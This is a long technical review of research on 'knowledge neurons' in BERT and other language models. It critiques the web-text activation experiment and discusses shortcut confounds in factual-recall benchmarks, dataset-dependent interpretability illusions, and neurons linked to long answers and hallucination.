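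A person with an Italian-sounding name is quite likely to speak Italian, so a model can often name the right language for someone it has no information on. In *E-BERT* (2019), Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze made a harder version of LAMA by removing questions that could be answered this way. For example, they asked BERT whether "Jean" or "Marais" was a common French name. If BERT associated either with French, they removed the question about the language of the actor Jean Marais, because a correct answer would not show that BERT had any information about him.

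The names of places and organisations can also hint at the answer. Mallen and colleagues found that one earlier set of questions includes one about the capital of the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", which is Marseille. In PopQA, models were fairly accurate at naming the country something is in, whether or not the subject was well known, but on questions about directors and authors the larger models did clearly better on popular subjects. A model should recall famous subjects more easily, so the similar accuracy on country questions suggests that it was often working from the name.

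### Guesses and agreement between wordings

If a model's answers are guesses, they should change when the prompt is reworded, and BERT's often did. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large, the most consistent model they tested, gave the same answer to both prompts in 61.1% of paraphrase pairs. Depending on the template, it gave the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw as Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg. It answered correctly in every wording for only 29.5% of facts. BERT-base, the model in which Dai and colleagues looked for neurons, did so for 27.0%, not much above the 23.1% achieved by always giving the most common answer.

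Agreement between wordings is still weak evidence of recall. A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, and BERT-base gave matching answers to 46.5% of pairs of wordings even for facts it got wrong in every wording. A method that treats whatever the wordings share as the fact can therefore mistake a shared error or bias for it.

Elazar and colleagues also compared BERT-large's vectors at the blank. In the last layer, the vectors grouped mostly by template and much less by subject, so sentences about different countries with the same wording had more similar vectors than differently worded sentences about one country. The vectors must still depend partly on the subject, because the answers change with it, but the template strongly influences them at the position where Dai and colleagues score neurons.

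### Causal tracing on each kind of answer

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. Meng and colleagues had used these facts to argue that the model recalls facts in its middle feed-forward layers. For 510 of them, the model may have used a shortcut to reach the answer. The template favoured the answer in 355 of these cases and a person's name hinted at it in 175, with 20 cases in both groups.

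Separately, 365 facts concerned subjects that were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised. With overlaps removed, 703 facts (58%) are suspect for at least one of these reasons, and 478 look like recall. Saynova and colleagues could not check for guessing because that required several wordings of each fact, and they used only one.

Some of the prompts are unsuitable. The next word after "professionally plays the sport of ice" is "hockey" whoever the player is. Eight prompts contain the word "not". In one of them, Louis Bonaparte's language is not the language of the ___, but the dataset's correct answer is "French".

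The researchers then assembled separate sets of predictions for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, using LAMA facts and ParaRel templates for seven relations. On each set they repeated causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used. It adds noise to the subject, which tends to make the model's original answer less probable, then restores one internal vector at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. The table describes the sets and the results for GPT-2 XL.

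| Kind of prediction | How the researchers selected it | Example | Where restoring feed-forward output helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Well-known subject, correct in at least five wordings, no shortcut detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | Middle layers, at the end of the subject |
| Shortcut | Invented subject, same answer in at least five wordings, one shortcut detected | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine | No position stood out |
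| Guess | Obscure subject, answer given in only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from": Ohio (correct answer: Philadelphia) | Late layers, at the end of the prompt |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | Late layers, at the end of the prompt |

The selection process counted an answer as given if it was among the model's top three. The recall set supports the original account of the middle layers more clearly than before. But an equal mixture of recall, shortcuts and guesses produced much the same result, even though two thirds of its predictions did not involve recall. An average over a whole dataset can therefore look like evidence about recall even when the model produced most of the answers in some other way.

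The sets differ in more than recall. The models were generally more confident in the recall set, and when Saynova and colleagues looked only at low-probability predictions, the end of the prompt mattered more. Their filters also miss some shortcuts; for example, GPT-2 XL linked an invented "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy. They used page views to judge what a model had memorised, which is a reasonable but imperfect guide. Across the 22 models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, page views had an average correlation of 0.70 with the probability a model gives to a name.

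The results still raise doubts about knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues found these neurons mostly in BERT's top layers, at the blank. The nearest equivalent in GPT-2 XL is the late layers at the end of the prompt, which mattered a good deal for guesses and ordinary text but much less for recall. This is only suggestive, because Dai and colleagues searched only at the blank, and Saynova and colleagues did not test BERT, which, unlike GPT-2 XL, reads text in both directions.

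### The case for curated prompts

Curated prompts let researchers control the wording in ways that ordinary text does not. To measure the effect of suppressing a neuron, researchers need a known answer at a known position. To say which relation the neuron serves, they need sentences that differ only in the relation. The researchers who exposed the shortcuts also relied on this control. With templates, Cao and colleagues could hide the subject and leave everything else in place, and Saynova and colleagues could insert the names of invented people.

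Carefully chosen prompts can also reveal damage that random ones miss. Meng and colleagues first trained GPT-2 XL on single facts from zsRE, an older benchmark that checks for side effects on randomly chosen unrelated facts. Accuracy on those barely moved, from 24.2% to 23.2%. They also trained the model on false facts from CounterFact and tested it with prompts about related subjects. The share of cases in which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The edits also differed between the two tests, so the choice of prompts may not explain the whole gap, but random web sentences would probably have missed much of this damage too.

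Ordinary text also has shortcuts. When Cao and colleagues placed a relevant passage before the prompt, BERT improved mainly where the passage contained the answer or allowed BERT to work it out. Petroni and colleagues blanked out answers in real Wikipedia sentences, but BERT was trained on Wikipedia and may have seen those sentences. If suppressing the Dublin neurons had no effect on the model's predictions in a travel article, the model might be copying "Dublin" from two sentences earlier. A fair test of the causal claim would use facts that the model recalls without an obvious shortcut, in natural sentences that it has not seen and whose surroundings do not reveal the answer.

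## The test on web text

After finding knowledge neurons with ParaRel templates, Dai and colleagues measured how active the neurons were on text from the web, and concluded that knowledge neurons generalise to open-domain text. The conclusion rests on this one experiment. It gives some support to the activation claim but none to the causal claim, because the researchers never suppressed the neurons on these texts.

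Nobody seems to have published a critique of the experiment. The criticisms below are inferences from the paper's description and figures, except for the error rates for distant supervision and one point from the LessWrong thread.

### Building BINGREL

Dai and colleagues searched Bing for texts about each of the 27,738 ParaRel facts and called the collection BINGREL. They made three kinds of prompt from it:

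- Fact prompts come from 210,217 texts that contain both the subject and the object. The researchers blanked out the object, so one text about Dublin became "Our trip in ___, the capital and largest city of Ireland".
- Subject prompts come from 266,020 texts that the researchers collected for the subject alone. Here they blanked out a random word.
- Random prompts are a random selection with no particular connection to the fact.

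This gives an average of 7.6 fact prompts and 9.6 subject prompts per fact. The researchers ran BERT on the prompts and averaged the activations of each fact's neurons at the blank. They did the same for the suppression test's baseline neurons, which had been chosen by activation alone.

| Neurons | Fact prompts | Subject prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 0.485 | 0.019 | −0.018 |
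| Baseline neurons | 2.472 | 2.312 | 2.244 |

The earlier version of the paper used only 50 facts per relation and different search settings. Its averages for the knowledge neurons were 0.451, 0.020 and −0.018, so the result does not depend on the particular sample of facts or the exact cut-offs.

Because the researchers blanked out the object, BERT's input for a fact prompt contains "Ireland" but not "Dublin", unless the text mentions Dublin twice. The neurons therefore can't be responding merely to the two names appearing together. Something else in the text must account for the difference.

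The contrast with the baseline is less sharp than it looks, though. The knowledge neurons' 25-fold higher average on fact prompts than on subject prompts means little, since activations can be negative and the lower average is close to zero. In absolute terms, the average rises from subject prompts to fact prompts by 0.466 for the knowledge neurons and by 0.160, about a third as much, for the baseline neurons, which were not selected for their effect on the answer. Something besides the fact itself therefore probably raises activations on fact prompts, most likely the kind of word that is missing.

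### The highest and lowest sentences

For a few facts, the paper also lists the two texts that activated the neurons most and the two that activated them least. All of these texts name both the subject and the object. The table shows the four texts for Dublin, followed by some from the earlier version. The objects are filled back in.

| Fact | Text | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| (Ireland, capital, Dublin) | "Our trip … in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland" | 6.36 |
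| | "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" | 5.77 |
| | "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland" | 1.27 |
| | "in Ireland's famous city, you can enjoy the Dublin experience" | −0.30 |
| (Kurt Schwertsik, place of birth, Vienna) | "Kurt Schwertsik was born in 1935 in Vienna" | 4.96 |
| | "Kurt Schwertsik studied at the Vienna Academy of Music" | −0.31 |
| (Solomon Islands, official language, English) | "English is the official language of Solomon Islands" | 11.08 |
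| | "Teach English in Solomon Islands" | 0.24 |

These sentences are better evidence than the averages that the neurons are sensitive to the relation. All four Dublin texts shown to BERT contain the word "Ireland" and a blank in place of "Dublin", but the neurons are far more active on the two that describe Dublin as the capital.

Part of the pattern may still come from the kind of word the blank requires. In "the ___ experience" and "the ___ Academy of Music", the blank is part of a longer phrase, and the activation is about −0.3. In the sentence about an iconic destination, the blank clearly stands for a place, and the activation is 1.27, well above the average for subject prompts, even though the text doesn't state the fact. The Solomon Islands example is harder to explain this way. "Teach ___ in Solomon Islands" almost certainly requires a language, as does the sentence about the official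 language, but the activation is 0.24 for the first and 11.08 for the second.

The neurons may be responding only to key words, since every high-scoring text in the table contains the words that a template for the relation would use ("capital", "born" or "official language"). The LessWrong commenter Paul made this point about the sentences for Baku. The examples therefore show that the neurons respond to a template's key words in a new sentence, but not whether they respond to text that conveys the fact in other words.

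The search for neurons had not used these sentences, but BERT's training data may have included some of them. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, which many websites copy, and "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" reads like the first line of an encyclopaedia article.

### Texts that name both entities without stating the fact

Dai and colleagues relied on distant supervision, which labels text automatically using a database, and did not check whether each text states its fact. If the database lists Dublin as Ireland's capital, any text that mentions both Dublin and Ireland is assumed to state that fact.

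*Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) introduced this idea as a way to train a program that finds facts in text. Mintz and colleagues matched 1.8 million facts from the database Freebase to Wikipedia articles. They assumed only that a sentence containing both entities "might express" the relation. "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" is useful for learning to recognise that one place lies within another, but a sentence about the Edict of Nantes and the Protestants of France is much less useful. They expected such errors and combined evidence from many sentences to limit the effect of any one. Even so, only 67.6% of the 10,000 facts their program extracted were correct.

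Several groups have since checked by hand how often the assumption fails. For each relation, Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, sampled 100 sentences from the *New York Times* and 100 from Wikipedia. For place of birth, also a ParaRel relation, 35% of the *New York Times* sentences and 20% of the Wikipedia sentences did not state the fact. For nationality, the figures were 38% and 20%. News reports often mention a person and their country together because something happened there, and readers don't need to be told the person's nationality.

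Later checks found similar or higher error rates. In *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021), human annotators confirmed 69.1% of the facts that distant supervision had assigned to a test set of *New York Times* articles. Keinan, Cohen and Tsarfaty (2026), in *HeRE*, labelled two sets of 500 passages from Hebrew Wikipedia and found that 61.4% of one set and 52.0% of the other stated the relation in question. The rate also differed widely between relations.

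None of these figures comes from Bing results, which include advertisements and listings, and the share of BINGREL texts that state their fact is unknown. If that share is similar to those above, between a fifth and a half of the fact prompts do not express the fact.

This noise does not necessarily favour Dai and colleagues. If the neurons respond only when a text states the fact, the other texts lower the average, and 0.485 understates the response. Suppose 60% of the texts state the fact and the rest produce the same average as the subject prompts, 0.019. The texts that state it would then average about 0.80. But if the neurons respond equally to both kinds of text, both would average 0.485. So we can't tell from the overall average whether the neurons are sensitive to the relation.

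*Manual Evaluation Matters* gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. BERT models trained to recognise relations often predicted the relation that the database listed for two entities even when no sentence in the data expressed it, probably because the models had learned to rely on the entities' names. Automatic labels can't expose this mistake, because they too depend only on which names appear.

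### The missing comparisons

Fact prompts and subject prompts differ in which word is blanked out, as well as in whether the text states the fact. A fact prompt always blanks out the object, which is a name in most ParaRel relations, while a subject prompt can blank out any word, often a common one such as "of" or "the".

A neuron that makes city names more likely, but has nothing to do with Ireland, would be active in "Our trip in ___, the capital and largest city of Ireland", where BERT predicts a city. It would be inactive in "Ireland is famous for its ___ countryside", where BERT predicts an adjective. If each fact's neurons responded to general categories such as cities, languages or companies, they could produce averages much like those in the paper. The random prompts don't rule this out, because their missing words too rarely belong to the right category.

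This would also explain why the baseline neurons are slightly more active on fact prompts. Dai and colleagues chose them because they were active on ParaRel prompts, where the blank also replaces the object. A better control would blank out a place name in both kinds of text, as in "We flew from ___ to the west of Ireland".

The experiment also lacks a comparison with other facts that have the same relation. It uses new texts about the same facts that were used to find the neurons. This is reasonable for testing whether a Dublin neuron responds to new sentences about Dublin, since nobody expects it to respond to a sentence about the currency of Japan. But showing that the neuron is specific to Ireland would require sentences about other capitals, and a random selection from 34 relations contains few of them.

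The two Dublin neurons might fail this comparison, because both are also among Baku's four neurons, which had an average activation of 9.40 on "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan".

### What the averages leave out

The paper gives one average per kind of prompt. The earlier version also plotted an average for each relation, but neither version gives the spread or the share of facts for which the neurons were more active on the fact prompts. An average of 0.485 could come from a modest rise for nearly all facts, or from a large rise for a minority and none for the rest.

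The examples suggest that the response is very uneven. If only half the fact prompts state their fact, and the others average −0.6 (about the lowest figure among the paper's examples), the prompts that do state it would average about 1.6. That average would be lower if more of the prompts stated their fact or if the others averaged above −0.6. The 6.36 for the best Dublin sentence is therefore far from typical, and for many facts the neurons may hardly respond to web text. This would not be surprising, since BERT-base can't produce the right answer for about a third of these facts in any ParaRel wording.

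The figure of −0.30 suggests that the researchers measured activation before applying gelu, which is another problem because only the values after gelu affect the rest of the model. The averages before and after gelu can differ greatly. If a neuron's value before gelu is 2 on half the texts and −2 on the other half, the average is zero. Gelu turns these values into about 1.95 and −0.05, which average 0.95. An average of 0.019 on subject prompts therefore doesn't show that the neurons were inactive there, since they may have been strongly active on some texts and well below zero on others.

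Finally, a neuron's activation doesn't show how much it affects the model's answer. The baseline neurons were about five times as active as the knowledge neurons on fact prompts, yet suppressing the baseline neurons on ParaRel prompts hardly changed the probability of the right answer. To find out whether the knowledge neurons matter for web text, the researchers could have suppressed them on the fact prompts and measured how far the probability of "Dublin" fell. They already had the prompts and correct answers.

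### No replication on web text

No published study seems to have repeated the BINGREL experiment or reused its dataset. The instructions for the researchers' code do not mention a downloadable copy of the texts. Anyone who collected them again would get different texts, because search results change. That difference would make a second collection valuable, since *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that many neurons' apparent meanings disappeared on another dataset.

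The independent replication *knowledge-neurons* reproduced the suppression and amplification results for ParaRel prompts only. It also includes code for the decoder models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which predict each word from the words before it. Its list of unfinished tasks includes finding a good dataset for such models, because the object in a ParaRel prompt isn't always at the end. BINGREL has the same problem. In "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", a decoder model would have to predict "Dublin" with no preceding words. Only texts that mention Ireland and the relation before Dublin would be usable.

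Researchers have applied the search method to decoder models, but not with web text. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) adapted it to Llama-2-7B as a baseline for a new method. The tests used questions on subjects such as biology and physics, and facts in several languages from a multilingual version of LAMA.

Balogh applied the method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 curated prompts, and the result contradicts the one for BERT. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers included words as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points, whereas removing neurons with high attribution scores should lower it. The ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores, or the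 neurons may behave differently when all 20 are removed together.

Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT. The experiment covers one layer of a small model, and taking the top 20 neurons for each prompt is less strict than requiring them to recur across several wordings of a fact. Still, the experiment shows that Dai and colleagues' results can't be assumed to hold for decoder models, which include nearly all of today's leading language models.

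### A better test, using Dublin

A better experiment would start from real web sentences and change one phrase at a time, keeping the blank in the same place. The table shows an example with a sentence about a trip. Each column gives the expected activation if the neurons respond to one particular thing.

| Sentence | The fact about Dublin | Capitals in general | The word "capital" | Any place in Ireland |
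|---|---|---|---|---|
| "After a night in ___, the capital of Ireland, we drove west" | High | High | High | High |
| "… the seat of Ireland's government …" | High | High | Low | High |
| "… a lively port in Ireland …" | Low | Low | Low | High |
| "… the venture capital hub of Ireland …" | Low | Low | High | High |
| "… the capital of Portugal …" | Low | High | High | Low |

The blank replaces a city's name in every row, so the kind of missing word is constant. Each of the four explanations predicts a different pattern, but all four fit the averages Dai and colleagues report. Real neurons might show a mixture, such as high activation for Ireland's capital and moderate activation for Portugal's. The second row is not a perfect paraphrase, because in a few countries, such as the Netherlands, the government sits outside the capital.

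Edited sentences are partly artificial, so the experiment should also include unedited ones. Researchers would collect texts that mention Dublin and Ireland, sort them by whether they state that Dublin is the capital, and blank out "Dublin" in both groups. Language models can now do much of the sorting. Keinan and colleagues asked models whether a passage asserts a given relation. The best open model, Gemma-4-31B-it, scored 0.844 out of 1 on held-out passages, on a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. It scored 0.776 on relations absent from the data used to choose the model. People would still need to check a sample, especially for relations that texts tend to imply rather than state.

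The test should exclude texts that mention "Dublin" elsewhere, because BERT could copy it. It would also help to match the two groups on the probability BERT assigns to "Dublin" at the blank. Otherwise the neurons might simply be more active wherever BERT assigns the answer a higher probability.

For each fact, researchers could pair every sentence that states it with every sentence that doesn't, and report the percentage of pairs in which the neurons are more active on the sentence that states the fact. Chance is 50%. Readers could then see whether the neurons pass the test for most facts or only a few. Researchers should measure activations after the GELU.

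To test for a causal effect, researchers would suppress the neurons on the same sentences. If the neurons help BERT recall that Dublin is the capital, suppressing them should make "Dublin" much less probable in "After a night in ___, the capital of Ireland", but hardly less probable with "a lively port in Ireland" instead. If the probability fell equally in both, that would suggest that the neurons promote the word "Dublin" rather than help recall the fact. As a comparison, researchers could suppress an equal number of neurons chosen for their effect on other sentences with the answer "Dublin".

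Testing on new facts would also help, though it would check the method rather than the Dublin neurons. Dai and colleagues adjusted their search settings for each relation. A stricter procedure would choose the settings using one set of facts and report results for another. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar split when looking for neurons tied to a whole relation in Llama 2. For each of 12 relations, the researchers held out 50 facts whose subjects had not appeared in the search, then deactivated the neurons on prompts about those facts. Their prompts were curated, but the same split would work with web text.

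## How activation changes from one dataset to another

A neuron that is active on web texts about Dublin may also be active on texts about something else. The example sentences Dai and colleagues published could not show this, because they come from texts that all name both Dublin and Ireland. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues took the opposite approach in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which appeared the same month as the first version of Dai and colleagues' paper. They started with a unit of BERT, ran a large amount of ordinary text through the model, and read the sentences that activated the unit most. What those sentences had in common depended on which dataset the text came from.

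### One unit with three apparent meanings

The researchers used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels published online. For each sentence, they took BERT-base's final-layer vector at the special token that begins every input. People often use this vector as a summary of the sentence. The researchers call each of its 768 numbers a neuron, but "unit" is a safer word because the numbers belong to the residual stream, not to a feed-forward layer.

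Their main example is unit 221. The table gives three of the corpora.

| Corpus | Sentences | What activated unit 221 most |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" |
| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | Dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940 |
| Online novels | 198,085 | People taking something out, such as a business card from a pocket |

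Someone who looked only at Quora would conclude, from consistent examples, that the unit represents song titles.

To find out how common this is, the researchers picked units at random and collected the ten sentences in a corpus that activated each one most. Two people judged whether each set of ten shared a pattern, without knowing which sets were random sentences instead. Both found a pattern in 80% of the units' sets and 14% of the random sets. A unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora, but that average may rest on few units. The researchers report 25 units, but the sets for the four corpora also add up to 25, which suggests 25 sets from a smaller number of units.

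Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, each of which mixes all 768 units in random proportions. There is no particular reason to expect BERT to use a random mixture for anything, so a clear pattern among the top sentences is poor evidence that a unit has a function of its own.

### Why the pattern changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the effect by distinguishing three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

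- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A **local concept** has no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no line through the space leads to steadily more of them.

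The four corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier identified a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. Suppose each sentence is a point on a map, and unit 221 measures how far east it lies. The easternmost Quora questions and the easternmost sentences from novels may be equally far east but hundreds of miles apart from north to south. Each group looks coherent because neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things, but the two groups have nothing else in common. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so groups that match on unit 221 can still differ in the other 767.

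The distances between sentences support this account. Where annotators saw a pattern, the top sentences were more often about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The measure of this similarity averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. Both values are low on a scale that runs to 1, so closeness probably explains only part of what the annotators saw. The annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

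Unusual sentences added to the effect. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences.

Mixing the corpora and reading a single top ten would usually have hidden one of a unit's patterns. When the researchers compared a unit's top ten sentences in two corpora, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus scored higher than every top sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would have come entirely from one corpus.

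BERT does seem to have some global concepts, or directions that keep their meaning across corpora. The researchers sorted each corpus into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This would happen by chance for 1.7% of unit-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single corpus and for 1.9% in all four, where the word's frequency usually changed the same way in every corpus. The 1.9% is higher than the roughly 0.5% expected if the corpora were unrelated, but fewer than a tenth of the relationships found in one corpus held in all four, and many of the words involved were very common, such as "can", "is" and "are".

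### Whether this contradicts the test on web text

Dai and colleagues found that knowledge neurons were more active on web texts naming both parts of a fact than on other texts. This is compatible with finding units whose meaning changes from corpus to corpus, because Dai and colleagues asked whether a neuron is active on text about its fact, while Bolukbasi and colleagues asked what else makes a unit active. The Dublin neurons could respond to every sentence that calls Dublin the capital and still be most active when somebody opens a briefcase in a collection of novels. Their low average activation on random prompts makes frequent activity elsewhere less likely, but it doesn't rule out the rare, strong activations that make up a top ten.

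A LessWrong commenter also thought the two papers did not directly contradict each other, and listed four possible reasons for the apparent discrepancy, starting with the most plausible.

The first was that knowledge neurons are more specialised than the average unit and correspond to global concepts. This is possible, since Dai and colleagues chose a few neurons out of 36,864 for their effect on an answer, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues chose units at random. Neo, Cohen and Barez make a similar argument in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) about "next-token neurons", whose output vectors closely match the vector for one token. They expect these neurons to behave more consistently than others, but did not test this.

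Their own examples suggest that a neuron may be consistent only in its output. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes the word "number". One attention head activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases like "passport number". A neuron's output vector is the same in every context, but the contexts that activate it can vary widely. A neuron could therefore specialise in making "Dublin" more probable and still be active in many texts unrelated to capitals.

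The commenter next suggested that the choice of dataset matters, because ParaRel sentences isolate a single relation and so make specialised neurons easier to find. This is probably true, but ParaRel is also a very narrow sample of English, and narrow samples produce the illusion, so the use of ParaRel is as much a reason for doubt as a defence. Using more varied text helps. Neo and colleagues searched 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing, and found that the prompts that most strongly activated a neuron usually came from about four of the Pile's component datasets. They acknowledge that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

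The third suggestion was the attribution method. Selecting neurons by their effect on an answer gives different neurons from selecting at random, but they aren't necessarily specialised. In an experiment described below, Chen, Dejl and Toni adapted Dai and colleagues' method to multiple-choice questions. The neurons it found for one subject affected answers in unrelated subjects almost as strongly as answers in that subject.

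The commenter considered the choice of layer the least plausible explanation, and the evidence supports that ranking. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and saw the same effect, and most of Dai and colleagues' neurons are in the top layers, close to the one where the illusion was studied. A more important difference is that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the residual stream, while Dai and colleagues examined feed-forward neurons. Even so, knowledge neurons may be subject to the same illusion. A feed-forward neuron's top sentences are those whose incoming vectors lie furthest along the direction of its input weights, and Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences along a single direction. The neuron's direction was learned in training, so it may well be more meaningful than a random one, but the geometry that produces the illusion is the same.

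The most direct check would be to measure the two Dublin neurons' activations on Quora questions, encyclopaedia articles and novels, and read the sentences from each source that activate them most. If most of those sentences were about capital cities in all three sources, the case for specialised neurons would be much stronger.

### The same answer with different active neurons

Activation can also change while the question and the answer stay the same. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared prompts written by people with prompts produced by algorithms, using facts from LAMA and two decoder models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The human prompts came mainly from ParaRel. One algorithm searched for five-token strings that make the model answer well, whether or not the strings make sense. To ask which continent a place is in, it put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough"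 after the place's name. Another algorithm produced five vectors that don't correspond to any words.

These prompts worked better than normal English. OPT-1.3b answered 28.8% of questions correctly with human-written prompts, 46.1% with the nonsense strings and 58.0% with the vectors. Some of the improvement may not come from better recall. The algorithms tuned each prompt on up to 1,000 facts with the same relation, so they could have learned which answers are common.

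Kervadec and colleagues counted a feed-forward neuron as active for a template if its activation was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects. For each pair of templates expressing the same relation, they calculated the overlap as the number of neurons active for both divided by the number active for at least one. The overlap was between 33% and 66% for templates of the same type, and between 13% and 26% for templates of different types. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the activations in any layer, even for relations it had not seen in training.

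Among templates of the same type, pairs that shared more neurons gave the same answer more often, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.66. For templates of different types, the correlations were close to zero (−0.04 to 0.13). The number of shared neurons is therefore a poor predictor of whether two prompts give the same answer, unless the prompts are of the same type.

The paper calls every feed-forward neuron a "knowledge neuron", without using attribution scores. Each model has about 100,000 or more of these neurons, so the overlap would look the same even if only five were responsible for a fact and all five were active for every type of prompt. The result shows that the model processes the prompts differently overall, but not that the fact depends on different neurons.

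When a neuron is active in one dataset and quiet in another, researchers can conclude that its activity depends on context. If it is highly active in two unrelated contexts, it probably has more than one function or responds to something that nobody has identified yet. Researchers can't conclude that the model lacks the fact in the dataset where the neuron is quiet. If the Dublin neurons were quiet in a travel blog, BERT might be predicting "Dublin" through other neurons or copying it from an earlier sentence, or the blog might not require the fact. To test whether the model can still produce the fact, researchers have to check its answers.

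### Neurons for long answers

The facts so far have had one-word answers. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni looked for neurons behind longer answers, such as how a cell uses the energy from electrons. They made each question multiple-choice, so that the model, Llama-2-7B, only had to produce the letter of the right option. They then calculated attribution scores for the letter, much as Dai and colleagues did for a word. They used three phrasings of the instructions and shuffled the options.

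This creates an obvious problem, since many high-scoring neurons simply help the model produce letters. The researchers dealt with it in two ways. They multiplied each neuron's attribution score by

log(number of questions / (number of questions for which the neuron scores highly + 1))

which favours neurons that matter for few questions. With 552 questions, a neuron that scores highly for five of them has its score multiplied by about 4.5, and one that scores highly for 100 has it multiplied by about 1.7. They also discarded any neuron that scored highly for more than 30% of questions. The discarded neurons promoted option letters, punctuation and common words such as "and". About 13 neurons per question remained for school subjects such as biology and physics.

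The extended version of the paper gives the changes in the probability of the right answer.

| Neurons | Intervention | Same question | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | Doubled | +932% | +922% |
| | Set to zero | −85.7% | −85.3% |
| Chen, Dejl and Toni's method | Doubled | +77% | +18% |
| | Set to zero | −27.7% | −5.0% |

The adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method found neurons with very large effects on almost any question, which suggests that they mostly help the model handle the multiple-choice format. The new method's neurons are more specific, but their effects are much smaller. Much of the effect that attribution detects on this task therefore comes from neurons that have little to do with the subject matter.

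Chen, Dejl and Toni also pooled the neurons for each subject and compared the pools. The overlap between two subjects ranged from 0.35, for mathematics and geography, to 0.49, for biology and geography. In a separate set of questions about people and organisations, the overlap between languages was only 0.02 to 0.13. They infer that neurons tend to store concepts from several subjects but from only one language. The shared format could also explain this, because the questions on every subject used the same English instructions, while the other dataset's instructions were translated into each language.

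Finally, the researchers tried to predict the right option for new questions from a subject's neurons alone. The predictions were right for 96% of biology questions, 67% of chemistry questions and 89% of geography questions. The full model, prompted in the normal way, scored 96%, 71% and 89%. The researchers take this as a sign that the neurons' activity reflects the model's reasoning to some extent.

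Details in the extended version make this result much less impressive. There were only about 20 questions per subject, so the difference in chemistry amounts to roughly one question. The researchers had replaced the wrong options with options from other subjects, so a chemistry question might have only one option about chemistry, and recognising the topic would often be enough to answer it. The method also used gradients rather than activations to predict answers. It chose the option whose probability had the largest total gradient with respect to the selected neurons, which also depends on all the later layers. Without the same test on randomly chosen neurons, it is hard to say how much the selected ones contributed.

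This leaves long answers largely untested. The model never wrote one, and recognising a correct explanation among four options is easier than producing it.

### Hallucination neurons in other domains

The most extensive tests of transfer between datasets concern a different kind of neuron. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity indicates that a model is hallucinating, or giving a plausible but false or unsupported answer. They sampled several answers to each trivia question, measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was producing the answer, and trained a classifier to separate true answers from false ones. The training penalised the classifier for using many neurons, so it relied on only a few. Of these, the ones whose activity pointed towards a false answer are the hallucination neurons, which make up less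 than 0.1% of all neurons.

Hallucination neurons differ from knowledge neurons, which are each tied to one fact and which researchers select for their effect on the answer. Researchers select hallucination neurons because their activity correlates with false answers, whatever the question. Such a general warning signal should work for any subject, whereas a neuron tied to a fact about Dublin wouldn't be expected to help with biochemistry. Hallucination neurons are therefore useful mainly as a comparison, because they show what can happen when researchers find neurons on one dataset and test them on others.

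At first, the neurons seemed to transfer well between datasets. Gao and colleagues used them to train classifiers for six models on trivia, then tested the classifiers, without retraining, on questions from web searches, biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist. The classifiers beat ones built from random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons. Their accuracy was 66% to 76% on biomedical questions and 70% to 84% on trivia.

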